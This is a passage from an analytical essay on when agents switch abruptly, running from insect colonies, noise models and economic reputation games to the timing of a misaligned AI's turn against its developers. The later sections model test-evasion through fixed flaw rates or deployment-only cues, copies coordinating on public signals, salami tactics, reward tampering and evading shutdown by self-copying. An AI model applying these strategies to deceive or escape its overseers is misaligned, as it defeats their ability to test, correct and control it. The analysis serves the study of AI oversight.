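A colony may also have reason to raise both kinds of young when it knows exactly how long the season will last. Poitrineau and colleagues suppose that each extra worker makes all the others slightly less productive, as might happen if a larger colony has to forage further from the nest. In one of their examples, a lone worker can provide for 0.05 young a day, and this figure falls by 0.0008 with every worker. The season lasts 200 days, and 1.5 per cent of workers die each day. If deaths among reproductives are small enough to ignore, their formulas give this schedule:

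- Until day 107, raise only workers, until there are about 22 of them.
- From day 107 to day 140, use 46 per cent of output to replace workers that die, and the other 54 per cent to raise reproductives.
- After day 140, raise only reproductives.

Without crowding, the same colony would raise its first reproductives on day 176. Crowding therefore reveals the goal little more than halfway through the season, and the overlap lasts 33 days. Yet the colony changes its behaviour abruptly on both dates, as Border's firm did when it reached its target and went on paying for upkeep.

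Poitrineau and colleagues point out that reported overlap is sometimes only this kind of upkeep. A colony that is still raising workers may have stopped growing weeks ago, so biologists have to count the workers as well as the brood to tell when accumulation ended. Greene reported overlap in many *Polistes* paper wasps, whose workers die at a high rate, which fits this explanation. The evidence on crowding is mixed. Many studies find that output per worker falls as colonies grow, but others find no effect, and some find that division of labour makes larger colonies more productive per worker.

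A limit on the queen's egg-laying has much the same effect as crowding, because beyond a certain number of workers there aren't enough eggs for them to raise. Mitesser and colleagues think this may explain the overlap in *L. malachurum*, and their first calculations support the idea, although workers of this species can also lay eggs.

They also suggest that some overlap may not be best for the colony. A sweat bee worker can sometimes leave to hibernate and found her own nest the next year, which may serve her interests better than the colony's. However, conflict within the colony needn't make the switch gradual. In the model from *Sex-allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* (Avila and colleagues, 2019), queens and workers disagree about how much to invest in males and in new queens. This disagreement changes the date of the switch, but the colony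 still switches completely.

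## Noise, limited knowledge and many decision makers

An uncertain final date can make the best switch gradual, as it does for some annual plants. Even when the best switch is sudden, real agents can switch gradually because they make mistakes. Premise 4 is only that the AI acts close to the best policy, so it is consistent with mistakes.

A common way to model them is to let the chance of switching depend on how much the agent would gain. Let Δ be the gain from switching now instead of waiting, which is negative below the threshold, and let τ be the amount of noise in the agent's choices. At each step the agent switches with probability

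1/(1 + e^(−Δ/τ)).

At the threshold, Δ is zero and the chance is one half. As τ shrinks towards zero, the formula turns back into a threshold rule. Here is what it gives for an agent that stays at a fixed distance below its threshold, measured in units of τ:

| Noise units below the threshold | Chance of switching at each step | Chance of switching within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 99% |
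| 5 | 0.67% | 49% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.5% |

An agent that made no mistakes would wait forever in all four cases. Noise makes an irreversible switch happen earlier on average, because an agent that wrongly waits can switch a step later, but one that wrongly switches can't go back.

Suppose the gain from switching rises by one noise unit every 100 steps. Half of the agents switch at least 500 steps before they reach the threshold, and four-fifths switch between about 690 and 380 steps before it. If the gain rises ten times as fast, agents have less time to switch by mistake, and half switch at least 27 steps early, which is 2.7 noise units below the threshold instead of 5.

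Each of these agents still acts abruptly, and only the timing is uncertain. If the act is reversible, an agent five noise units short of its threshold acts on about one step in 150, then usually goes back to waiting. An observer would see these occasional lapses long before the lasting change.

### Rewards for randomness

In reinforcement learning, developers often add randomness on purpose so that the system tries actions it would otherwise neglect. They reward the system for the *entropy* of its choices, which measures how unpredictable those choices are. If an agent switches with probability p, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. An agent that maximizes pΔ plus τ times the entropy switches with the probability given by the formula above.

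Rewarding an agent for randomising is especially useful in timing problems. *Exploratory Optimal Stopping* (Dianetti, Ferrari and Xu, 2024) points out that an agent receives the final payoff only when it stops, so one that always waits never learns what stopping would bring. The paper also shows that an agent that already knows the best policy can't do better by randomising unless it is rewarded for doing so.

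The reward makes an agent more likely to switch within a given period if it decides more often. An agent five noise units short has an 8 per cent chance of switching within a year if it decides once a month, and a 91 per cent chance if it decides once a day, although its situation is the same. Dong (2022), in *Randomized Optimal Stopping Problem in Continuous time and Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, shows that the ordinary entropy reward makes an agent stop too early as the steps get shorter.

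Dong's remedy is to reward randomness in the rate of stopping per unit of time. The best rate is then e^(−(V − g)/λ), where g is the payoff from stopping now, V is the value of keeping the choice open and λ is the weight on the reward for randomness. If V exceeds g by five times λ and time is in years, the agent stops at a rate of 0.67 per cent a year, however often it decides. A larger λ makes training converge faster but takes the agent further from the best policy for the original problem.

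In *Reinforcement Learning in Real Option Models* (2026), Dianetti and colleagues instead reward unpredictability in the stopping date as a whole. They consider a firm that can leave a market at any time in return for a lump sum. Without the reward, the firm should leave when market conditions fall to a critical level, but with it, the chance that the firm has left rises only when conditions reach a new low. The firm behaves as if it had picked a threshold at random on the first day and kept to it. If conditions stay a little above their previous low, the firm can wait indefinitely, whereas the agent in the table would eventually make a mistake.

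This kind of randomness also tends to bring the switch forward. In the general theory, the agent has a 1 − 1/e chance, or about 63 per cent, of having stopped by the time an agent without the reward would stop. This is because the reward is proportional to −y ln y, where y is the chance that the agent is still waiting, and is highest when y is 1/e, or about 37 per cent. At that point a small change in y barely changes the reward, so the agent decides as it would without one.

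As the weight on the reward falls to zero, the firm's rule converges to the ordinary sharp threshold. An AI might therefore switch at scattered times in training and at a single threshold in use, if its developers removed the randomness before deploying it. But if it had learned its timing by trial and error, it would have switched too early many times in training, where the developers could see it. An AI that worked out the timing by reasoning would not need those trials.

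### Controllers that go to extremes

Despite the randomness in their training, many simulated robots learn to use their motors often at or near full force, even when the motors can apply any force within a range. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) reports this for robots that learned tasks such as walking, running and balancing a pole. When the researchers allowed only full force in either direction, the robots generally did about as well. This held for several quite different training methods.

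The maximum principle explains much of the result. In most of the tasks, the reward depended on how the robot moved and not on how much force it used, so the Hamiltonian was linear in the force. A penalty proportional to the amount of force adds a third option, no force, to full force in either direction. A penalty on the square of the force makes the best force vary smoothly. One of the pole-balancing tasks penalized force, and there the robot swung the pole up with full force and then used almost none to keep it upright.

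Developers who want smooth movement can penalize the use of force, but this can interfere with learning. When rewards were rare, robots that could choose small forces learned to avoid the penalty and never found the reward, while robots restricted to full force found it.

Later methods try to get the benefits of both. In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) start with a few coarse actions and add finer ones during training. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) adds finer actions only where the finer distinctions seem valuable. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) penalizes abrupt changes between consecutive actions.

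Extreme actions can also be a side effect of the training method. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk. The neural network produces a number of any size, which a fixed function then squeezes into the range the muscle allows. When the researchers rewarded entropy before the squeezing, 71 per cent of muscle commands were within 5 per cent of a limit. The share was 30 per cent with no entropy reward and 19 per cent when they rewarded entropy after the squeezing.

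An even larger difference appears in *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a simulated humanoid in a maze used nearly full force for 0.7 per cent of its actions under one training method and 92 per cent under another.

The clearest test uses a simulated cart, whose problem is nearly the same as that of the driver who should accelerate fully and then brake fully. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, trained a controller for the cart by a standard method. The controller needed 31.6 steps on average, against 30.3 for the best policy, but its thrust averaged only 69 per cent of the maximum and reached 90 per cent in only about a third of its steps. The reinvesting agent could likewise spread its switch over ten years and lose only 4 per cent of its total.

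Shamass then changed the training to push the controller towards the thrust limits. The controller learned to use nearly full thrust 99 per cent of the time, but it did not learn to reverse at the right moment, so the cart reached its target in only 2 per cent of runs.

These experiments are relevant to premise 2 but hardly to premise 3. A robot's motor may reverse many times a second, and none of these robots has to build up resources before pursuing its goal.

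### Not knowing how close the threshold is

An agent can also switch at the wrong time because it doesn't know its exact state. *Information-Constrained State-Dependent Pricing* (Woodford, 2008) studies this in firms deciding when to review their prices. A firm's best price changes with market conditions. A full review reveals the best price but has a fixed cost, so a firm that always knew how far its current price was from the best one would review it as soon as the gain exceeded the cost.

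But keeping track of the market takes attention too. Woodford cites research at one firm where managers' work on price reviews cost seven times as much as physically changing the prices. In his model, the firm pays θ for each unit of information it uses to decide whether to hold a review. He measures information by how much it reduces the entropy of the firm's beliefs. Learning for certain which of two equally likely things is true takes 0.69 units.

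Woodford lets the firm choose any signal it likes, and derives the best one in *Inattention as a Source of Randomized Discrete Adjustment* (2008). It contains only a yes or a no, because the firm would be wasting attention on any further detail. The answer is also partly random. Let L be the gain from a review after paying for it, Λ the chance that the firm holds one, and Λ̄ the average of that chance over all the situations the firm expects. Then

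Λ/(1 − Λ) = Λ̄/(1 − Λ̄) × e^(L/θ).

This is the noisy-choice formula with the cost of information in place of the noise, and an extra factor that favours whatever the firm usually does. Near the threshold, the firm gains or loses very little by holding a review, so it isn't worth paying to find out which side it is on. Further away, mistakes cost more and the firm makes fewer of them.

Suppose a firm reviews its price in 10 per cent of months. The chance of a review is also 10 per cent when the review would just pay for itself. It rises to 45 per cent when the net gain is 2θ and 94 per cent when it is 5θ. Even when the price is exactly right and a review would waste 2θ, the chance is 1.5 per cent. Woodford thinks this helps explain why real firms make so many very small price changes.

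If information is free, the model becomes an ordinary threshold rule. If it is extremely expensive, the firm has the same chance of holding a review in any given month, whatever its situation. At costs in between, a large enough shock makes almost every firm act, since even inattentive managers notice it.

Noise usually makes an agent act too early, but costly information can make it act late or not at all. Suppose an AI has one chance to act against its developers and is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 3. It can investigate before deciding. With these numbers, Woodford's formulas give:

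| Cost of a unit of information | Chance of acting when it would gain 1 | Chance of acting when it would lose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 46% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |

When each unit of investigation lowers the AI's payoff by 1, the AI misses more than half of its real opportunities. When each unit lowers the payoff by more than about 1.64, the AI neither investigates nor acts. Because the possible loss is three times the possible gain, an AI that knows little should do nothing.

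The chances in Woodford's model are smooth partly because he assumes that recalling the date of its last review costs the firm as much as any other information. If memory were free and other information very expensive, the firm would hold reviews at fixed intervals, and its behaviour would be sudden again. An AI can usually read the date easily, so if it knew roughly how fast its position was improving, it might decide in advance which day to act.

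### Lumpy factories and a smoother total

The combined investment of many factories can hide sudden changes at individual factories, just as the combined output of many insect colonies can hide sudden changes in individual colonies. In an average year, about 8 per cent of the American manufacturing plants in Cooper and Haltiwanger's data invested almost nothing, nearly 19 per cent invested more than a fifth of the value of their capital, and about 10 per cent sold more equipment than they bought.

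Plants seem to make small investments regularly and large ones occasionally, which is less all-or-nothing than a simple threshold rule predicts. A model in which every investment has a fixed cost can match the number of large bursts only by predicting far too many years with no investment.

Two plants with the same shortage of capital may act differently. Ricardo Caballero and Eduardo Engel (1999) explain this by supposing that each plant's cost of adjusting varies randomly from year to year. A plant with a small shortage then invests only in a year when adjusting costs little, while one with a large shortage invests in almost any year, so the chance of investing rises smoothly with the shortage. Woodford shows that his inattentive firms behave exactly like firms whose costs vary in one particular way. Someone who saw only when the firms acted couldn't tell whether inattention or varying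 costs explained their behavior.

Suppose there are 600 copies of the factory that refits every six years because its ideal mix of machines drifts by one point a year. If their last refits were spread evenly over the past six years, the total is steady at 100 refits a year. If they had all opened on the same day, all 600 would refit in one year and none in the next five.

A shared shock can make some of the factories refit at the same time. Suppose new technology moves the ideal mix by two points. A third of the factories, 200 in all, were due to refit within two years, so they refit immediately. The others move closer to their thresholds but don't act, and total investment is uneven for years afterwards. Mark Doms and Timothy Dunne found that total manufacturing investment rises and falls with the number of plants having their largest bursts of investment, so the jumps don't average out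 completely.

Prices can restore some of the smoothness. When many plants want to invest in the same year, wages and interest rates rise, and some plants postpone investing. In some models of the whole economy, this removes nearly all the extra unevenness that thresholds would otherwise create.

The total can also respond slowly because some decisions are hard to reverse. In a model fitted to data on individual firms' investment, Baley and Blanco (2024) find that fluctuations in total capital last twice as long because firms can't resell equipment for what they paid.

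### Copies with the same threshold

Suppose that 1,000 misaligned AIs, like the factories, switch at different times, each when its capability reaches a certain level. If these levels follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2 per cent of the AIs have switched by the time capability reaches 70, 16 per cent by 85, and half by 100. The first AI typically switches at around 51. Each AI may switch suddenly and only after most of its growth, but people watching all of them would have a long series of early cases to study.

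The amount of warning depends on how many different AIs there are. With 100 different AIs, the first switches at around 62 on average, and with ten, at around 77. If all 1,000 AIs are copies of one model with a threshold of 100, none has switched at 99. If there are ten different models with 100 copies each, the first switch still comes at around 77, but all 100 copies of that model switch together.

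Different models may also be similar because their developers use similar data and methods. If the thresholds of any two AIs have a correlation of 0.9, most of the uncertainty is about where the group's average threshold lies, and individual thresholds vary around that average with a standard deviation of only about 4.7 points. Among 1,000 AIs, the first would then switch about 15 points below the average, compared with 49 points below if the thresholds were independent.

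Noise can make some copies switch early even when all the copies are identical. If 1,000 copies are all ten noise units short of their shared threshold and make mistakes independently, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one switches within 100 steps. If they all make the same mistakes, because they reason in the same way from the same information, the chance is 0.5 per cent, and they all switch together.

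Woodford's firms differ from the second group. If each of 1,000 firms has an independent 10 per cent chance of holding a review in any given month, about 100 do so every month. With perfectly shared signals, none would hold a review in most months and all 1,000 would in the others. Woodford argues that the firms have no reason to want shared signals, because such signals also carry information about what other firms are doing, which takes attention and doesn't help a firm set its own price.

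Copies of an AI may also share a threshold without reaching it at the same time. If the threshold depends on what each copy could gain where it is deployed, a copy that manages a company's bank accounts may reach it long before one that suggests recipes. The developers would then see early cases in the most sensitive jobs. If it depends on something all the copies have in common, such as the model's overall capability or the number of copies in use, they reach it together.

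Woodford allows one exception, which may apply to AIs. When a firm's profit depends on what other firms do, the firm benefits from getting signals that the others also see. Factories that all invest at once drive up one another's costs, so each has a reason to choose a year when fewer others are investing. An AI that acts against its developers may have the opposite incentive, because it is more likely to succeed if other copies act at the same time. The copies would then have a reason to wait for a cue they could all see, such as a date or a public event, and could use it without exchanging messages.

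## When an overseer watches and responds

In most of the models so far, nothing reacts to what the agent's behaviour reveals. The timing of a frost, for example, doesn't depend on whether a plant has started to make seed. But an AI's developers might react. Economists have studied a similar situation, in which rivals are unsure what a firm wants or clients are unsure what an adviser wants.

### The chain store

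The standard model comes from Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. A chain store has a branch in each of many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival enters, the store can give in and share the market, or it can start a price war that hurts both of them. Here is one set of payoffs that fits the model:

| What happens | Rival gets | Store gets |
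|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, store gives in | ½ | 0 |
| Rival enters, store starts a price war | −½ | −1 |

Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone knows the payoffs, the store can't frighten off later rivals by fighting the first few, even though fighting seems the obvious strategy. In the last town the store has nobody left to frighten, so it gives in, and the rival enters. In the second-to-last town a price war can't change what will happen in the last, so the store gives in there too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, even if there are a hundred.

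In Kreps and Wilson's version, the rivals are slightly unsure of the store's payoffs. Suppose they think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it does better in a price war than by giving in. A strong store always fights. A "weak" store has the payoffs in the table, but it can pass for a strong one by fighting.

Let n be the number of towns left, including the present one, and let p be the rivals' current estimate of the chance that the store is strong. Kreps and Wilson find an equilibrium, which means that each side's policy is the best reply to the other's. A rival stays out if p is above (½)ⁿ and enters if p is below it. A weak store is certain to fight if p is at least (½)ⁿ⁻¹. Otherwise it fights with just enough probability that a price war would raise p to exactly (½)ⁿ⁻¹. With a starting p of 1/10, this gives:

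| Towns left | p | Rival | Chance that a weak store gives in to a rival who enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | Stays out | 0 |
| 4 | 10% | Stays out | 22% |
| 3 | 10% | Enters | 67% |
| 2, after one price war | 25% | Enters half the time | 67% |
| 1, after two price wars | 50% | Enters half the time | 100% |

With three towns left, for example, the rival meets a strong store 10 per cent of the time and a weak store that fights another 30 per cent of the time. He has a 60 per cent chance of gaining ½ and a 40 per cent chance of losing ½, so he enters. If the store fights, the next rival knows there is a one in four chance that it is strong.

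The weak store has to randomise because it would have reason to break either fixed rule. If weak stores always gave in with three towns left, rivals would take a price war as proof that the store was strong and never enter again, so a weak store would do better to fight. If weak stores always fought, rivals would learn nothing from a price war. The next one would enter anyway, and the store would have paid for the war and gained nothing.

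Randomising happens only in the last four towns, however long the chain is. A rival enters only if the store has at least an even chance of giving in, so each price war at least doubles p. From 10 per cent, p can rise to 20, 40 and 80 per cent, and above 50 per cent no rival enters. At most three rivals can therefore enter before the store first gives in. With more than four towns left, a weak store that met a rival would rather fight than lose everything that follows. No rival enters the first 97 towns in a chain of a hundred, or the first 9,997 in a chain of ten thousand.

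A much smaller doubt has nearly the same effect. If the rivals think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is strong, they still stay out while more than ten towns are left. The number of encounters left matters, not the time they take. Kreps and Wilson also consider a rival who chooses more and more often, for proportionately smaller stakes. In the limit, he stays out until "the very last instant".

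### A hostile adviser

An AI that turns on its developers is more like the agent in Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) than like a store that finally gives in to a rival. In Sobel's model, someone must decide whether to trust an agent with uncertain motives, and the agent can show that it is reliable only by what it does. Such an agent benefits from building a reputation through good service and, in some situations, from later exploiting it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how governments manage secret sources of intelligence, say that early trust-building typically precedes exploitation in models of this kind.

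Kreps and Wilson's method can be used to work out when the exploitation starts. Suppose an overseer has a hundred equally important jobs to give an adviser, one after another. The adviser has a 10 per cent chance of being a friend, who does every job honestly, and is otherwise hostile. The overseer gains 1 from an honest job, loses 1 from a betrayal and gets 0 if she withholds the job. A hostile adviser gains 1 by betraying her, 0.2 by doing a job honestly and 0 if he gets no job.

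On the last job, a hostile adviser is sure to betray the overseer, so she should hand the job over only if the adviser is at least 50 per cent likely to be friendly. With two jobs left, she needs only 25 per cent, because a hostile adviser may do the first job honestly to get the second. The threshold halves with each additional job remaining.

| Jobs left | Chance that the adviser is a friend | Chance that the overseer hands over the job | Chance that a hostile adviser betrays her |
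|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 22% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 80% | 57% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 100% |

The last four rows assume that the adviser has been honest and has kept getting work. The overseer is right to trust the adviser at first, although the adviser is probably an enemy, because even an enemy will do the first 96 jobs honestly. Those jobs therefore leave her estimate of the chance that the adviser is not an enemy at 10 per cent. The next three honest jobs raise it to 50 per cent, because many hostile advisers would have betrayed her by then.

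The switch comes late here and each betrayal is sudden, but the timing isn't fixed. Even an overseer who knew the adviser's payoffs exactly could give only the probability of betrayal on each of the last four jobs. About 78 per cent of hostile advisers betray her on one of those jobs, and the rest lose the work before betraying her. If she employed many hostile advisers who randomised independently, she would see betrayals rise over several jobs.

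### When the pretence ends sooner

The long quiet period depends on patience. In the chain-store game, a weak store that values the next town's profit at less than a third of this town's gives in to the first rival who enters.

It also depends on pretence requiring little sacrifice. While the rivals stay out, a weak store never has to fight the price wars it seems ready for. In a second version by Kreps and Wilson, a single rival returns in every round and may also be strong, meaning that he gains by entering even if a price war follows. A strong rival always enters, and a weak one can imitate him. A weak store then has to keep losing money in price wars to protect its reputation, and so does a weak rival. In each round a weak player usually holds out but has a small chance of giving up, so a weak store may reveal itself at almost any time. Overseers might get the same result from tests that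 a misaligned AI could pass only by giving up some progress toward its goal.

A pretence can also keep working after everyone has stopped believing it. Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that every rival might know the store was weak without being sure that the others knew. The store could then keep fighting, and each rival would still stay out for fear of a fight.

The store's rivals and the adviser's employer see plainly what the other side did, but an observer often gets only noisy signs. *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) models a predator that uses the sounds of a forest to hide its approach, while its prey listens and decides whether to stay alert. If the forest is safe, a noise is no more likely after three noises in a row than after none. If a predator is coming, a run of noises becomes more likely to continue the longer it lasts, a pattern that prey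 would miss if they listened only for a loud crash.

### Sellers who leave eBay

Evidence from the auction site eBay suggests that sellers do let their reputations decline before they stop selling, though perhaps not deliberately. Buyers can rate a sale as positive, neutral or negative, and anyone can read a seller's full record. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, used these records to follow sellers over time. Their earlier working paper (2006) sampled 819 sellers of gold coins, coin sets, laptops and Beanie Babies (collectable soft toys). The median seller had 397 positive ratings and one negative.

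Just before they left the site, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. The reputation models predict this for sellers with few sales left to protect. But a seller who was short of money, or had lost interest, might also send parcels late and ignore complaints. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, so some of them may have left because business was bad, and we can't tell from the ratings which sellers had planned to cheat.

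Another finding suggests that effort can drop long before the end of a seller's career, since a first bad rating can come at any point. When sellers got their first negative rating, their weekly sales went from growing by 5 per cent to shrinking by 8 per cent. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first had. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's explanation, which is based on the same family of models, a seller with a perfect record works hard to keep it. After one bad rating there is less to protect, so a seller of the worse type makes less effort. The change is also moderate on average, although a few sellers may have turned to fraud while many carried on as before.

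Buyers may not need to wait for either event. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) fits a model to eBay data and estimates that 25 transactions are enough to predict a seller's type with a likelihood above 95 per cent. This can happen only if better and worse sellers get different ratings early on. The hostile adviser reveals nothing in 96 jobs because it can copy a friendly adviser perfectly and is patient enough to do so. Many real sellers seem to lack either the ability or the patience.

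### An AI that can't tell a test from real use

The hostile adviser can time its betrayal because it knows how many jobs are left. An AI might not even know whether the job in front of it is real. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, work through the case of a coding assistant that can either write secure code or insert a security flaw. The company gives it 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. In the simplest version, the model makes these assumptions about a misaligned AI:

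- It can't distinguish tests from real use and doesn't remember earlier inputs, so it has to pick a single chance, x, of inserting a flaw, and apply it independently to every input.
- The company notices every flaw in testing, and one flaw is enough to stop the release.
- The AI gains 1 from each flaw in real use. It gains nothing from secure code or if the company doesn't release it.
- Nobody stops the AI once it is in use.

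The AI passes all the tests with probability (1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰ and, if released, inserts 10,000x flaws on average. It should therefore choose x to maximize

(1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000x.

Raising x slightly increases the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/x and reduces the first at a proportional rate of 1,000/(1 − x). These rates are equal when 1 − x = 1,000x, so the best x is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

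| Chance of a flaw per input | Chance of passing every test | Flaws in use, if released | Expected flaws overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.05% | 61% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.2% | 14% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

This AI is as likely to insert a flaw on the first input as on the last, so its behaviour is neither late nor sudden. A threshold rule needs a state variable that the agent can observe, and this AI can't even tell a test from real use.

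The company catches a misaligned AI 63 per cent of the time. If the company initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the AI was misaligned, a perfect test record should lower that chance only to about 27 per cent. If the company wrongly assumed that a misaligned AI would insert flaws at a fixed rate of 1 per cent, the same record would lead it to put the chance at less than 1 in 20,000.

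With ten times as many tests, the AI's best rate would fall to about 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of flaws in use would fall to one. But the AI would still pass about 37 per cent of the time. In this model, more tests limit the damage without making the company more likely to discover the AI.

Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference. Suppose the AI also gets some reward for writing secure code. According to Kovařík and colleagues' formula, if it values that reward at more than 1/1,001 of a flaw, it should never insert a flaw, because the steady gain from remaining in use is worth more.

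Suppose that secure code is again worth nothing, but that some real inputs carry a sign that can never appear in a test. By the same calculation, if more than 1 in 1,001 real inputs carry such a sign, the AI does best to write secure code whenever it doesn't see one. It then passes every test, and if 1 per cent of real inputs carry the sign, it inserts 100 flaws. More tests can't catch an AI that waits for the sign, and they make waiting more attractive to an AI that would otherwise risk inserting flaws without it.

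The reverse can happen if tests, rather than real use, often contain giveaways. An input without a giveaway then looks like real use, so the AI may misbehave on it. A few tests realistic enough to have no giveaway might catch this misbehavior.

An AI that could always tell tests from real jobs would write secure code in every test and insert a flaw in every real job. It would switch suddenly, on the day of release. People have already built machines that work this way. Kovařík and colleagues mention Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests, and HP printers that accepted other firms' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later update. HP programmed the rejection to start several months after that update, which made it harder to detect.

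The company may also miss some kinds of harm. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI that can also "pretend", which means doing whatever best serves its goal without any risk of detection, such as writing code that is slightly worse than it could be. A misaligned AI with this option would never be fully honest. If pretending is worth more to the AI than 1/1,001 of an open flaw, it does best to pretend on every input and never insert an open flaw. They warn against concluding from the simplest version that enough tests could make a misaligned AI harmless.

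### Small steps

An agent that can divide what it wants into small enough pieces may not have to choose between hiding and acting. Thomas Schelling illustrated such "salami tactics" in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with a child told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no single movement seems worth punishing.

Whether an agent can succeed by taking small steps depends a good deal on whether the overseer looks ahead. Suppose she would lose 10 units by shutting the agent down and loses 1 unit from each step. A single step doesn't justify a shutdown, but a series of a hundred does. If she recognises the first step as the start of such a series, she should shut the agent down at once. Small steps succeed against an overseer who judges each one separately, or who would lose more by responding than she expects to lose from the whole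 series.

Governments that spy on their friends rely on the second possibility. In a model from bin Oslan and Johnson (2024), in *Spies in a Barrel*, a spy chooses a level of spying, x, between 0 and 1 each year. The same number is also what the spy gains, what the host government loses and the chance that the host finds out. A host that finds out can end the relationship, which stops all the spying. It can also look away, and it then gets a benefit, v, from continued good relations, such as trade. If w is again the discount factor, the most spying that the host will tolerate is

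x = v(1 − w) / (w(1 − v)).

With v at 0.5 and w at 0.9, the host tolerates a level of 0.11. A spy who stays at that level collects 0.11 a year, which is worth 1.11 today. A spy who steals everything in the first year gets 1 and then has to leave, so restraint is slightly better. If v is only 0.4, the host tolerates 0.074, restraint is worth 0.74, and the spy should steal everything at once. The goal shows in the first year in both cases, but only on a small scale when the spy shows restraint.

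In this model, a host that cares more about the future counts more of its later losses, so it tolerates less and the spy has less reason to hold back. When v is 0.4, the spy benefits from holding back only if w is at most two thirds.

Punishment can raise or lower the level the host tolerates. Suppose v is 0.5 again and punishing a spy reduces the host's payoff by 0.1. If the host punishes the spy every time it detects spying, even when it continues the relationship, it tolerates a level of 0.093 instead of 0.11. If it punishes only when it ends the relationship, the loss gives it another reason not to respond, and it tolerates 0.133. An overseer may therefore tolerate more if its only response is drastic and causes it a large loss than if it routinely imposes small penalties.

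The spy has no accumulation phase because the amount it could steal never grows. Suppose instead that stealing everything would bring 1 this year and 5 per cent more each year, while the host still tolerates thefts of 0.11 a year. By waiting a year, the spy gets 0.11 now and keeps the chance to steal everything later, which after discounting is worth 94.5 per cent as much as doing so today. Waiting is better until stealing everything would bring about 2.02, so the spy takes small amounts for fifteen years and then takes everything. The large theft is late and sudden, but a host that measured the small ones carefully would have had fifteen years of warning. A host that foresaw the large theft would also tolerate less in the meantime.

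### Even stakes and a known end

An overseer can also move in small steps. *Credibility*, a course outline that uses a book by Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, lists this as a way to build credibility, with house-building contracts as an example. A customer who pays for each stage as the builder finishes it never has much money at risk. Axelrod's advice to keep the stakes even across the stages of a treaty rests on a similar idea.

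Yet the hostile adviser betrays the overseer near the end even though its hundred jobs all have the same stakes. Betrayal brings the same gain on every job, but it puts less future work at risk as the end approaches. Equal stakes rule out a best moment for betrayal only if the future also looks the same at every stage.

The overseer could bring this about by making the end of the work random. Suppose the work has a 1 in 10 chance of stopping after each job. However long the adviser has served, it can expect ten more jobs, including the present one. Doing them honestly is worth 2 to it, and betrayal is worth 1, so even a hostile adviser stays honest for as long as the work lasts. If the chance of stopping is 1 in 3, it can expect only three jobs, worth 0.6, and it betrays the overseer on the first.

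The arrangement can break down if one job is much larger than the others. If the adviser could gain 5 instead of 1 by betraying the overseer on that job, it would do the earlier, smaller jobs honestly and betray her on the large one.

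## How long a misaligned AI would wait

A hostile adviser who knows how many jobs are left can plan a betrayal by counting back from the last one, but a misaligned AI usually wouldn't know how many opportunities it had left. If it waited, it might become more capable and so more likely to succeed, but its developers might also retrain or replace it before it acted. Premise 3, that the agent crosses the threshold late, depends on how fast its chance of success grows compared with how fast the risk of being retrained or replaced accumulates.

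### What the AI would be waiting for

The best-known account is the treacherous turn, which Bostrom named in *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, the AI cooperates more and more skilfully as it gets smarter, then strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough to win. The state variable is the AI's strength relative to the people who could stop it.

LessWrong's entry on the treacherous turn distinguishes the ability to take things by force from the ability to stop operators from shutting the AI down or changing its goals. An AI might gain the second ability long before the first. Suppose it has copied itself onto servers its developers don't control, but can't seize anything important. It can survive discovery, so it could start acting on its goal openly and on a small scale years before it could take over.

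Some of Bostrom's turns involve no waiting. In one of his examples, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is already powerful enough to implant them, it acts as soon as it has the idea, so nobody could have uncovered the plan a year earlier.

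An AI trained on rewards could be similarly tempted by *reward tampering*, which means taking over the mechanism that issues the rewards so that it gets the highest possible reward for ever. Its developers would shut it down if they caught it trying, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that it would have to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that the AI might wait until people relied on its services so heavily that they would give up control willingly.

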